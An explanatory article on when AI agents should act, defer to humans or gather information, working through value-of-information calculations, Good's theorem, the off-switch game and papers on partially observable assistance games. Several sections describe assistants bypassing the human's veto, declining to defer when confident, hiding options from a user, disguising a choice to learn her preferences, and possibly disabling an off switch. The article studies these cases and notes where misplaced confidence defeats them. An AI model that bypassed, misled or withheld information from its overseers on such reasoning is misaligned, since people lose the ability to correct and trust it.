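# When an AI agent should seek new information rather than defer or act

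## The choice between acting, deferring and looking

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions with some aim, such as a person, a trading program or a robot. Agents rarely know everything that bears on a choice, but they can often find out more before choosing. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, treats finding out more as another action, one that uses resources such as time or money and has an expected benefit. Gathering information can therefore be compared directly with the actions it would inform.

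The question has become practical with language-model agents, in which a text-generating model plans, calls software tools and carries out tasks over many steps. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey of how such systems estimate their own reliability, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) ask when people should trust the system and when it should "defer, re-plan, ask, or stop". They also point out that different kinds of doubt need different remedies. An agent should ask the person who gave an instruction if it is ambiguous, and search or ask someone who knows if a fact is missing, but a single confidence score does not show which kind of doubt it has.

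An unsure agent can act on its best guess. It can take a cautious action, such as waiting or refusing, whose result is tolerable in every situation the agent thinks possible. It can defer, which means handing the decision, or a veto over it, to a human or another expert. It can ask a person for a fact and keep the decision for itself. Or it can look, which means getting a new observation from records, tests, sensors or the environment. Looking usually takes time, money or other resources.

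### A payment that may be a duplicate

In an invented example, a company's payment agent finds an outgoing payment with the same payee and amount as one that left the day before. Based on past experience, it assigns a probability of 0.9 to the payment being a duplicate and 0.1 to it being a genuine second payment. In the technical sense, the agent's belief is this set of probabilities, one for each situation it thinks possible, adding up to 1. Philosophers call such probabilities credences. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) gives the example of somebody who is 65% sure of rain and so has credence 0.65 in rain.

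Doing nothing about the payment is the baseline, worth 0 whether it is a duplicate or genuine. Cancelling the payment is worth +1 if it is a duplicate and −20 if it is genuine, perhaps because an unpaid supplier stops a delivery. Holding it is worth +0.6 for a duplicate, which somebody must still clear later, and −0.4 for a genuine payment, which arrives late. An option's expected utility is the sum of its payoffs, each weighted by its probability. With a 0.9 probability of a duplicate, this is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1 for cancelling and 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × (−0.4) = 0.5 for holding.

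With these payoffs, cancelling is better than holding only when the probability of a duplicate is above 0.98, and holding is better than doing nothing when it is above 0.4. An agent that is 90% sure of a duplicate should therefore hold rather than cancel.

Suppose the agent can also defer to a human who knows the answer, but using the human's time lowers the payoff by 0.5. The human cancels a duplicate (+1) and lets a genuine payment through (0), which averages 0.9, or 0.4 after the deduction. Suppose the agent can also look for itself, for example by querying a purchasing system that always reveals whether a second invoice exists, and that looking lowers the payoff by 0.2. The agent would then make the same choices as the human, for an average payoff of 0.9 minus 0.2, or 0.7.

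| Option | If duplicate (0.9) | If genuine (0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel | +1 | −20 | −1.1 |
| Hold | +0.6 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a human who knows (cost 0.5) | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| Perfect look (cost 0.2) | +0.8 | −0.2 | 0.7 |

Looking is the best option here. Deferring to an infallible human is slightly worse than simply holding, but only because of the penalty for consulting the human. Deferring and querying would tie if their penalties were equal.

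### What an observation is worth

The value of information is how much an observation is expected to improve the payoff of the agent's best choice, before subtracting the cost of observing. Lin and colleagues cite a 1966 paper by the engineer Ronald Howard as the classical source for the idea. In the payment case, the best choice without information is to hold, which yields 0.5, while the best choices with perfect information yield 0.9 on average. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.4, and getting it is better than holding whenever it costs less than that. No other observation can be worth more, because perfect information removes all uncertainty. The lecture notes for the University of Illinois' *ECE 307*, a course on engineering decisions, use the value of perfect information as an upper bound for this reason.

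The value of information depends on what else the agent could do. If the payment leaves in a minute and nobody can hold it, the best uninformed choice is to do nothing, for 0, and perfect information is worth 0.9 instead of 0.4. Consulting the human at 0.5, which was not worthwhile before, now yields 0.4, compared with 0 for doing nothing. A good cautious action makes information less valuable, so an agent that lacks one has more reason to look or to call somebody.

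Most observations are imperfect. Suppose the query gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whether the true answer is "duplicate" or "genuine". It then returns "duplicate" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 and "genuine" with probability 0.18. The table below splits each action's expected utility between the two answers by multiplying each payoff by the probability that the situation and the answer occur together.

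| Action | Answer "duplicate" | Answer "genuine" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel | 0.610 | −1.710 | −1.1 |
| Hold | 0.482 | 0.018 | 0.5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the query returns "duplicate", the agent's belief rises from 0.9 to about 0.988, just past the point at which cancelling becomes best. If it returns "genuine", the belief falls to 0.5 and holding is still best. An agent that looks and then chooses the best action has an expected value of 0.610 + 0.018 = 0.628, which is 0.128 more than the value of holding without looking. Looking is not worthwhile if it takes 0.2 off the agent's payoff. With that deduction, the query would have to err less than about 7% of the time to be worthwhile.

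Information has value only if some possible result would change the agent's choice. If the query were even less reliable, with errors 20% of the time, its value would drop to exactly zero. The agent's belief would still move, to 0.973 after one answer and 0.692 after the other, but holding is best at both values, so the agent would do what it would have done without the query.

This is easy to overlook when we judge a question by how much uncertainty it removes. Lin and colleagues describe such a rule for clarifying questions, in which the agent picks the question with the largest expected information gain about what the user wants and asks it if the gain exceeds the cost of asking. The rule is sensible when each thing the user might want calls for a different action. In the payment example, however, an agent following it would make the 20%-error query if the cost were low enough, even though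 the query is worth nothing.

A query's error rate does not determine its value either. Two other queries each get a tenth of one kind of payment wrong. The first misses a tenth of the duplicates but never labels a genuine payment as a duplicate, and it is worth 0.324. The second catches every duplicate but mislabels a tenth of the genuine payments. It is worth only 0.2, because its mistakes lead to the action that costs 20. If letting a duplicate through were the far more costly mistake, the second query would be worth more than the first.

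*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) shows when such reversals cannot happen. In Blackwell's sense, one experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, an agent using the first can achieve any expected result it could achieve using the second. Blackwell proved that this holds whenever the second experiment's results could be reproduced by adding random noise to the first's. A perfect query is therefore more informative than any imperfect one. Neither of the two one-sided queries is a noisy copy of the other, so which is better depends on the stakes.

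### When the human knows no more than the agent

Deferring to a human did fairly well in the first table because the human knew the answer and could take any action. Here, the human instead sees the same payment record as the agent, shares its belief of 0.9, and can only approve or reject the proposed cancellation. Approving is worth −1.1 and rejecting is worth 0, so the human rejects it and nothing is done. Asking the human subtracts 0.5, so deferring is worth −0.5, which is 1 less than the hold the agent could have placed by itself.

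The human brought no new information, and the veto also removed the option of holding the payment. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025), a paper on whether uncertain AI systems would let people switch them off, makes the general point that deferring may give an agent information but also changes which choices it has left. The payment case shows this effect even with a better-informed human. Suppose the human judges correctly 90% of the time, like the imperfect query. Giving that human a veto over cancellation is worth 0.610 before any cost, since every "genuine" verdict ends in doing nothing. If the agent asks the same human for the fact and keeps the decision, the value is 0.628, because the agent holds the payment after a "genuine" verdict.

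A gap of 0.018 is a weak argument against human oversight, and all these figures rest on the agent's own probabilities, which may be wrong. If only three in ten such payments were duplicates, holding them would lose 0.1 on average, while the agent expected to gain 0.5. Neth similarly argues that an agent's reasons for going ahead without asking can look sound from its own starting beliefs and terrible to anyone who does not share them. A person with a veto may catch an error that no calculation from those beliefs would reveal.

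The belief in a duplicate stayed at 0.9 in all of these variations, but the best option changed between looking and holding, and with no hold available even the expensive human became worth calling. An agent that uses a fixed confidence threshold ("ask when less than 95% sure") cannot adjust to such changes. In their discussion of agent control, Lin and colleagues explain that intervening above a set level of risk is optimal only if the benefit of intervening rises with the risk. Two tasks may be equally likely to fail, but a quick question may rescue one while the other has gone too far for any question to help.

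### Good's theorem

If looking uses no resources, an agent that satisfies some standard conditions never expects to do worse by looking first. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967 in answer to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reconstructs the puzzle. A horse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey rides it, and another given everything known about the race. The puzzle is why anyone should bet on the second probability rather than the first, when each is correct relative to its evidence.

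Before Good, Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the same answer in the 1920s but never published it, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931. Pettigrew thinks the real achievement was a definition that all three share, in which the value of a state of belief is the utility of the option it leads the agent to pick, and the value of evidence depends on the beliefs it is expected to produce.

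Write a for an action, e for a possible result of the look, P(e) for its probability, and E[U(a)] for the expected utility of a. The theorem is then:

Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ E[U(a) | e] ≥ maxₐ E[U(a)]

On the left, the agent looks and then takes the best action given the result. On the right, it takes the best action now.

To prove this, let a* be the action that is best now. After any result e, a* is still available, so the best action then has an expected utility of at least E[U(a*) | e]. Averaging over all results, weighted by their probabilities, shows that the value of looking first is at least E[U(a*)], the value of choosing now. The two are equal only if a* remains a best action after every result that could occur.

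The table for the 10%-error query shows the same thing. An agent that looks first can pick the best entry in each column, 0.610 and 0.018, for a total of 0.628, while an agent that chooses now must commit to a single row, and the best row total is 0.5.

The inequality depends on conditions that its proof leaves tacit, and *The Value of Knowledge*, by the philosopher Skyrms, sets them out. First, the agent must maximise expected utility in the standard form, where its choice of action is not evidence about the state of the world. Second, looking must leave everything relevant unchanged, including the actions available afterwards. Skyrms gives an example that breaks this second condition, from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it. A query that takes an hour also breaks the condition if the payment goes out in a minute,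 because the agent can no longer hold the payment when the answer arrives.

Finally, the agent must be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best action. If a prisoner expects somebody to tamper with his brain so that he believes the opposite of what the experiment shows, he has good reason to decline the experiment. Neth doubts that real AI systems could have this certainty, since exact updating is computationally intractable. Without that certainty, a rational agent may sometimes turn down free information.

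Wheeler reports a piece of Bayesian lore that the supposed exceptions to the theorem are just cases where learning has a hidden cost. This fits the match example well, since finding out used up the match. It fits the prisoner example badly, because the experiment there is free and harmless, and the problem is how the prisoner will interpret the result.

### Merged cases, and why more thought may not help

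The payment agent receives the same record, with the same payee and amount, for a duplicate payment as for a genuine one. Situations that differ but give the agent exactly the same input are called merged cases. Any rule that uses only the record must take the same action in both cases, or choose between actions with the same probabilities. The best such rule earns 0.5 on average, while someone who could tell the cases apart would earn 0.9. This difference of 0.4 is the information gap. It comes from the input, so changing the rule can't close it.

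Most merging, where different cases look identical to the agent, is harmless. For example, the agent may be unable to tell apart two duplicates from different offices, but it should handle both the same way. Merged cases are critical when they require different actions and a mistake would lead to a large loss, as with a payment where one mistake costs 20.

Would it help the agent to think for longer? Thinking takes the record, whatever else the agent has stored and perhaps some random numbers, and turns them into a conclusion. If all of that is the same in both cases, then any given conclusion is equally likely in both. Write x for everything the agent holds and t for the conclusion it reaches. Bayes's rule gives:

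P(duplicate | x, t) / P(genuine | x, t) = [P(duplicate | x) / P(genuine | x)] × [P(t | x, duplicate) / P(t | x, genuine)]

The last factor is 1. The odds stay at nine to one, after a second of thought or a week of it.

Blackwell's result also implies that a chain of reasoning that starts from the record cannot carry more information about the payment than the record did. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* states that a signal is at least as informative as any other that can be generated from it by additional randomisation, and the chain of reasoning is a signal generated from the record in this way.

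Thinking can still help. Suppose nine in ten such payments are duplicates. An agent that glances at the record and assigns a probability of 0.99 to a duplicate will cancel, losing 1.1 on average. Reading the same record more carefully would lower its probability to 0.9 and lead it to choose the hold instead, a gain of 1.6. Skyrms extends Good's theorem to this kind of learning, in which an agent thinks without receiving new information. The extension requires the agent to trust the process in advance, meaning that if it supposes it will end up with a certain probability for something, it should assign that probability now under that supposition. Thinking can bring an agent up to the best rule for its input, and whether the improvement is worth the time is a question about the value of computation.

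The exception is an agent that already has information that distinguishes the cases. Critics could say that Good had justified gathering new evidence but not using the evidence one has. Good replied, as Torsell recounts, that existing evidence is a kind of record, and that consulting a record is itself an observation. For example, an agent may have both invoices in its files but never have compared their numbers. The payment records match, but its files as a whole differ between the two situations, so comparing the invoice numbers will tell the cases apart without any new data from outside.

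For a language-model agent, the boundary is between what is already in its context or memory and what is not. The agent can find an invoice number on page forty of a loaded document by reading more carefully, but it must make a query to see an invoice in a purchasing system it has not opened. Lin and colleagues note that such agents generally keep no explicit probability distribution over situations; their beliefs are implicit in the model's parameters and context. An agent may therefore report the same confidence of 0.9 whether it has not read a line on page forty or has never retrieved the invoice.

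## An assistant unsure whether to book a hotel or delete files

The payment agent lacked a fact about the world that a purchasing system could supply. An assistant can also lack a fact about the person it works for. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of Rob, an AI assistant that has found an expensive hotel for its user, Alice, but doesn't know whether she would want it. Rob sees the same room at the same price whether Alice would enjoy the stay or resent the bill. These are merged cases, and Alice can tell them apart.

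### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models this kind of choice as a small formal game. A robot is considering an action worth some amount U to a human. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but only the human knows U. The robot has a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass the human, for a payoff of U, or switch itself off, for a payoff of 0. It can also defer by proposing the action and waiting for the human to either allow it or press the off switch.

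A rational human allows the action if U is at least 0 and presses the switch otherwise, which gives these payoffs:

| Robot's choice | Action would help (U > 0) | Action would harm (U < 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Act | U | U |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | U | 0 |

Deferring does at least as well as the other choices in both columns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational human is therefore never a mistake, and that it is the single best choice whenever the robot thinks U could have either sign. They compare this to Good's theorem, because the human's decision tells the robot whether U is positive. The advantage of deferring over the robot's next best choice is:

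Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }

The first quantity is the robot's average loss from always switching itself off, since it would miss the good actions. The second is its average loss from always acting, since it would carry out the bad ones. Without the human, the robot would choose the option with the smaller loss, and deferring avoids that loss.

In Russell's hotel example, which Neth also uses, every value of U between −40 and 60 is equally likely. Booking is worth 10 on average. Alice would approve with probability 0.6, and the hotels she would approve are worth 30 on average, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Neth adds a version in which the values range from −10 to 90, so Rob is 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel. Booking is then worth 40 on average, and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

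| | U between −40 and 60 | U between −10 and 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Book at once | 10 | 40 |
| Defer to Alice | 18 | 40.5 |
| Highest price of deferring worth paying | 8 | 0.5 |

These figures leave out the value of Alice's time. If an interruption lowers her payoff by 1, Rob should defer about the first hotel but book the second without asking. Like Rob with the second hotel, the payment agent was 90% sure, but its mistakes lost 20 times what a success earned. A mistake with the second hotel loses 5 on average, while a success gains 45, so Alice can prevent little loss by checking.

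Deferring helps only because Alice's decision depends on U. If she approved 60% of all proposals at random, deferring about the first hotel would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is less than the value of booking it. Real people fall between this and perfect judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who allows the action with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more errors. If β is 10, she allows an action worth 20 about 88% of the time and an action worth 1 about 52% of the time, so her mistakes are most common when little is at stake.

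If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring to such a human is:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(the human overrides the robot's best guess)

Here π′(U) is how fast the probability of approval rises as U rises. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the human's sensitivity to what is good for her. The second is what the robot would lose on average if overrides were random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate a large second term with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what to do and the toddler cannot judge its driving, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

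Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated what would happen if designers made a robot less certain so that it would defer more. The robot serves many customers with different tastes. The average payoff was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but lowered the payoff, and the loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from.

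The game also gives the robot no way to learn about U except from the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable its off switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. If a record of past bookings reliably showed whether Alice would want the first hotel, reading it would be worth 8, the same as deferring. Rob should then choose whichever takes less time and effort.

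### Two reasons an assistant might not defer

Neth gives two reasons why an assistant that is uncertain about our preferences might still not defer. The first is that it may not value information. Good's theorem does not cover every agent, and designers may have good reasons to build one it does not cover. They may want an assistant that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, as many people do, or one that uses ranges of probabilities when evidence is limited. Both kinds of agent sometimes prefer not to receive new information. So do agents that doubt they will update their beliefs correctly, and Neth expects advanced systems to have such doubts because they are physical machines that can malfunction.

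An invented example shows how extra weight on bad outcomes can do this. Suppose booking a hotel is worth 2 if Alice likes it and −1 if she doesn't, and the probability that she likes it is 0.9. To value an option, Rob starts with its worst payoff and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. Booking is then worth −1 + 0.9² × 3 = 1.43.

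Now suppose Rob can first hear Alice's opinion, which is wrong 10% of the time. If she says "no", she is equally likely to like or dislike the hotel. By Rob's rule, booking would then be worth −1 + 0.5² × 3 = −0.25, so he would do nothing. Before he hears her answer, listening leads to 2 with probability 0.81, to 0 with probability 0.18 and to −1 with probability 0.01. Rob values that at −1 + 0.99² × 1 + 0.81² × 2 = 1.29, less than the 1.43 from booking without listening. An agent that maximises expected utility would book after either answer, so listening would not make it worse off.

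This objection does not apply to the original game. If Alice is always right and her decision takes effect automatically, deferring earns at least as much as booking, whatever the value of U. Even an agent that dislikes risk or lacks exact probabilities then has no reason to avoid deferring. In the small example, deferring to an infallible Alice is worth 0.9² × 2 = 1.62. Doubts about updating do not matter either, because Rob only has to do what Alice decides. The objection does apply if Alice can be wrong, or if Rob hears her view and then makes its own choice. Neth ties it to the second case.

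Neth's other reason is that Alice's answer may be misleading. Rob might mishear her, or she might be deceiving Rob or herself about what she wants. In Neth's example she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether or not she would like the hotel. Deferring about the second hotel is then worth:

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

Booking at once is worth 40, which is more than deferring is worth if Alice's error rate ε is above about 1.2%. At 2%, deferring is worth about 39.7. Listening to Alice and then choosing is still worth 40, because Rob would book even after a "no". Rob can therefore satisfy every condition of Good's theorem and still refuse to give Alice a veto.

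The 1.2% tolerance is low, but it is specific to this hotel. For the first hotel, deferring is worth 18 − 26ε, and Alice could be wrong about 31% of the time before Rob did better to book. Neth correctly points out that for any error rate above zero, one can make Rob confident enough that deferring is the worse choice. But a Rob that confident also expects to gain little by refusing to defer. At a 2% error rate, it expects to gain 0.3 out of 40.

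Neth's fixed error rate is also harsh, since it makes Alice as likely to reject a hotel worth 90 as one worth 1. If her errors instead follow the formula of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, and so are more common when little is at stake, deferring about the second hotel is better than booking it until her overall error rate reaches about 8%.

The objection is more serious when Rob's confidence is misplaced. Suppose Rob believes that U lies between −10 and 90 when the right range is −40 to 60, and Alice errs 2% of the time. Rob books without deferring because it expects booking to be worth 0.3 more than deferring. In fact, booking is worth 10 on average and deferring about 17.5. Neth's high-stakes example, which also comes from Russell, is a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. An assistant confident that people would accept this might carry out the plan without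 asking them. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences exactly, but Neth argues that they would have to get the assistant's starting beliefs right instead.

### The File Deletion Game

Alice knew everything about the hotel that Rob knew. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and lets each side see only part of the situation. In its main example, a human wants an assistant's help to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether its code for the job is legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. The assistant can run the code, not run it, or defer to the human, who can approve or reject the run but cannot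 see which kind of code it is.

| Payoff if the code runs | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes a computer running version 1.0, while legacy code on version 2.0 only fails to delete the files. Not running the code is worth 0.

If the assistant always defers, a human on version 1.0 rejects the run because the payoff is +3 or −5 with equal probability, an average of −1. A human on version 2.0 approves it because the payoff is −1 or +5, an average of +2. The code therefore runs only in the bottom row, and the average payoff over all four cells is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

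The assistant can do better by running legacy code and deferring only when it has modern code. With legacy code, the payoff is +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. With modern code, the human rejects the run on version 1.0, for a payoff of 0, and approves it on version 2.0, for a payoff of +5. The average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of policies does as well. An assistant that shares the human's goals and works with a perfectly rational human should therefore run the code without consulting her half the time.

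Garber and colleagues do not give the assistant a way to seek new information, but we can calculate the value of doing so from their payoffs. The table below adds two policies to theirs, one in which the assistant acts alone and one in which it reads the operating system version before deciding.

| Policy | 1.0, legacy | 1.0, modern | 2.0, legacy | 2.0, modern | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
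| Act alone | +3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always defer | 0 | 0 | −1 | +5 | 1 |
| Run legacy code, defer on modern code | +3 | 0 | −1 | +5 | 1.75 |
| Read the version, then decide | +3 | 0 | 0 | +5 | 2 |

An assistant acting alone runs legacy code, which is worth +1 on average. In the table, it does not run modern code, because running it and not running it both average 0.

Reading the version is worth 1.5 to an assistant that could otherwise only act alone, but at most 0.25 to one that already mixes acting and deferring in the best way. This smaller benefit comes entirely from the cell where legacy code fails on version 2.0. An assistant with modern code gains nothing from looking, because the human already makes the right decision for it. If the assistant looks only when it has legacy code, each look gains 0.5 on average, so looking is justified if the effort it takes counts for no more than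 0.5. A real assistant could usually read the version with a single command and almost no effort. It would then not need to choose between bypassing the human and handing her a decision she cannot fully judge.

### Who knows more, and who should decide

Garber and colleagues also prove that the assistant can always defer without lowering the expected payoff if its observations are redundant, meaning that they add no information about the situation to what the human's observations already provide. If the human's observations are redundant given the assistant's, the assistant never needs to defer. Both results hold even if neither of them knows everything. The hotel example meets the first condition, since Rob knows nothing relevant that Alice does not. In the File Deletion Game, each side knows something relevant that the other lacks, so neither result applies.

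Communication can make one party's own observation redundant. If the human reports the version, the assistant has the information it needs to decide, and if the assistant reports the code type, the human does. Either way, the average payoff is 2, the highest possible. In this model, then, giving the human a veto doesn't lower the average payoff as long as the assistant can tell her everything it has observed.

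It is tempting to conclude that a better-informed human should receive more of the decisions. Garber and colleagues show that this can be wrong with a variant that has three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

| Payoff if the code runs | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first the human sees only the first digit of the version number. She approves running the code on version 2.0 and rejects it on the other two versions, where running it averages −0.75. The assistant's best policy is always to defer, for an average payoff of 1. Once the human learns to read the full version number, she also approves on 1.1, where running the code averages +0.5. The assistant's best policy is then to run type A code immediately and defer only on type B, for an average payoff of 4/3.

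The change comes from what the assistant gains or loses by running type A code without asking the human. When she saw one digit, she rejected this code on both 1.0 and 1.1, so bypassing her would have added +1 on 1.0 and −2 on 1.1. Now she approves it on 1.1 anyway, so bypassing her adds only the +1 on 1.0. Her new knowledge would have raised the average from 1 to 7/6 even if the assistant had kept deferring every time. Bypassing her on type A code adds the remaining 1/6.

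Taking information away from the assistant can reduce deferring too. In another of the paper's examples, an assistant offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code. Its fixes always help a novice, but they help an expert only if there are many bugs. An assistant that can tell "few", "some" and "many" apart defers in the first two cases and goes ahead when there are many, for an average of 11/6. If it can't tell "some" from "many", its best policy is to defer only when there are few. The average then falls to 5/3, because the assistant goes ahead when an expert's code has some bugs, and the expert would have stopped it.

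Garber and colleagues suggest that deferring can work as an implicit message. In the File Deletion Game, a human who knows the assistant's policy can infer that the code is modern when it consults her. This doesn't change her decision in that game, because she rejects on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0 either way. The surprising results about who defers also hold if the human ignores such messages. But in that case better observations can lower the average payoff, which cannot happen when both sides play optimally.

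All of this assumes that asking the human for feedback doesn't lower the payoff, that there is only one round, that both sides receive the same payoff and that the human is rational. Garber and colleagues cite earlier work by Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showing that the original off-switch result fails if asking for feedback lowers the payoff. A small reduction would not change the best policy in the File Deletion Game, because deferring on modern code raises its average payoff from 0 to 2.5. The shared payoff is a more worrying assumption. Garber and colleagues point out that the payoff may leave out things the human cares about, so an assistant that bypasses her to raise it may do something she would have wanted to stop. They also leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

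### Controlling what the human sees

An assistant that defers to a human often also controls what she sees before she decides. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* whether an assistant that fully shares the human's goals would ever hide information from her. They define an action as interfering with observations if it gives the human a less informative signal than another action with otherwise identical effects.

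Sometimes the assistant should reveal more. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, it installs CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics chips, on a machine that keeps no logs. The installation works half the time. The human can then do nothing, which is worth 0, or run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the installation worked and −2 if it did not. Without logs, running the experiment averages −0.5, so she does nothing. If the assistant turns on logging first, she runs the experiment only when it will work, for an average of 0.5. Emmons and colleagues also prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere.

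An assistant with private information may need to limit what the human sees. In a second example, the human asks for a list of the available CUDA versions and will install one of them. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with the machine's other software, but it cannot message her and can only remove versions from the list. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible ones, so that any version she picks will work.

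This seems to contradict Good's theorem, since the human does better with a shorter list. Emmons and colleagues resolve the contradiction by looking at the assistant's whole policy. If the human knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can learn from the short list which versions are compatible, which she could not learn from the full list. They prove that there is always a best pair of policies in which the assistant's policy, judged as a whole, does not interfere. But few users know an assistant's policy in such detail, and a user who does not know about the filter cannot distinguish a hidden version from one that was never available.

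If the assistant could send messages, it would no longer have this reason to interfere. It could show the whole list and mark the compatible versions. Emmons and colleagues caution that real messages take up people's time and can confuse them, which their proof does not account for.

Emmons and colleagues find another reason for the assistant to interfere, which is to learn what the human prefers. In their example, the human is choosing between two computers, both built around ordinary processors, and picks the one she likes better. The assistant will later have to choose for her between an ordinary machine and one built around graphics chips, and it does not know which she would prefer. It can make one of the present options look like a graphics machine and watch what she picks. The assistant gains information this way by misleading her about the choice in front of her. It could ask her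 instead, but Emmons and colleagues have in mind an assistant that makes so many decisions that constant questions would be a burden. The trick is unnecessary if the human can state her preferences through a separate channel.

Finally, a human who makes mistakes may choose better with less detail. Emmons and colleagues imagine a user choosing between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact values, while a summary identifies only the better setting, which the user then expects to be worth 4. In their model, the user is more likely to err when the options seem close in value. With an error parameter of 1, the average payoff is 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. The difference is small, and it depends on a model of human error that they did not test on people.

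They also simulated a game in which a human picks one of five products. The human sees one quality of each product, and the assistant sees a second quality of some of them and can hide products from her. When the assistant saw none of the second qualities, each product it hid lowered the average payoff. The more of them it saw, the more products it could usefully hide, but only up to a point, because hiding a product also kept the human from using what she knew about it. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, which meant making the choice itself.

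### When the human does not believe the warning

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, studies a case where the outcome depends on what deferring implicitly communicates. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show whether the shelf is sound or about to collapse. The human operator can't see this, but she knows how much she cares about safety and speed, and the robot doesn't. The grab is worth +430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. She puts the probability of a collapse at 0.3, so she calculates the grab's expected value as 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49.

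The robot can go ahead, or it can defer and take a penalty of 100. It thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the operator would mind the hazardous grab. Suppose it detects a failing shelf. If the operator understands that the robot defers only when the shelf is failing, she will stop the grab. Deferring then avoids an average loss of 0.5 × 840 = 420, which exceeds the penalty. It is worthwhile as long as the robot thinks there is at least a 0.12 probability that the operator minds.

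If she infers nothing from being consulted, she still believes the grab is worth +49 and approves it. She would stop it only if she put the probability of a collapse above about 0.34. The robot expects her to approve, so it goes ahead without asking, which saves the 100, and the shelf collapses. The operator could have vetoed the grab, but she could not have learned the crucial fact the robot knew from a request for approval that she took to be routine.

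Tong proposes designing the interface so that a request for approval is a credible warning, for example by keeping such requests rare. The failure also depends on the robot being unable to refuse the grab by itself in this game. If it could refuse without a penalty, it should refuse rather than go ahead, unless the other kind of operator would gain more than 840 from the hazardous grab. Deferring with a credible warning would still be better than refusing if that operator would gain more than 200, because she could then let the grab proceed.

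Over repeated rounds, the operator can learn about the danger even if she ignores the warnings at first. When the shelf is failing, 90% of grabs end in a dropped item or a toppled stack, which never happens with a sound shelf, so the first accident is enough to convince her. The robot can also keep deferring. Tong considers an operator who understands each request only after the round ends, so she approves the first hazardous grab and stops the later ones. Deferring is then better than always going ahead if the robot's probability that the operator minds is above 0.12 divided by the discount factor, the weight it gives to the next round relative to the present one. Tong leaves open which policy is best over many rounds.

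## A diagnosis made one test at a time

The assistant in the File Deletion Game had one thing to look up, the version of the operating system. A doctor with a new patient can choose among dozens of tests, each with its own price, and the best test to run next often depends on the result of the previous one. *Distribution Guided Active Feature Acquisition* (Li and Oliva, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who orders a biopsy if a blood value is low and an MRI scan if it is high.

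Machine-learning researchers call this problem active feature acquisition. A feature is one recorded property of a situation, such as a test result. For each patient, the system chooses which costly features to observe, one at a time, and when to stop and make a prediction. Ordinary feature selection instead uses the same list of tests for everybody.

### State, actions and objective

Aronsson, Rahbar and Haghir Chehreghani (2025), in *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies*, put the problem in a common form. The state is the set S of features observed so far, together with their values x_S. The available actions are to buy an unseen feature a at price cₐ, or to stop and predict the label y, which here is the diagnosis. The predictor f has to work with any subset of features, because different patients end up with different tests. The aim is to find a predictor and a buying policy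 that minimise

E[ ℓ(f(x_S), y) + α · c(S) ]

where S is now the final set of purchases, ℓ is the loss from the prediction, c(S) is the total price, and α sets how heavily spending counts against accuracy. Some versions instead put a cap on what the policy may spend on each patient.

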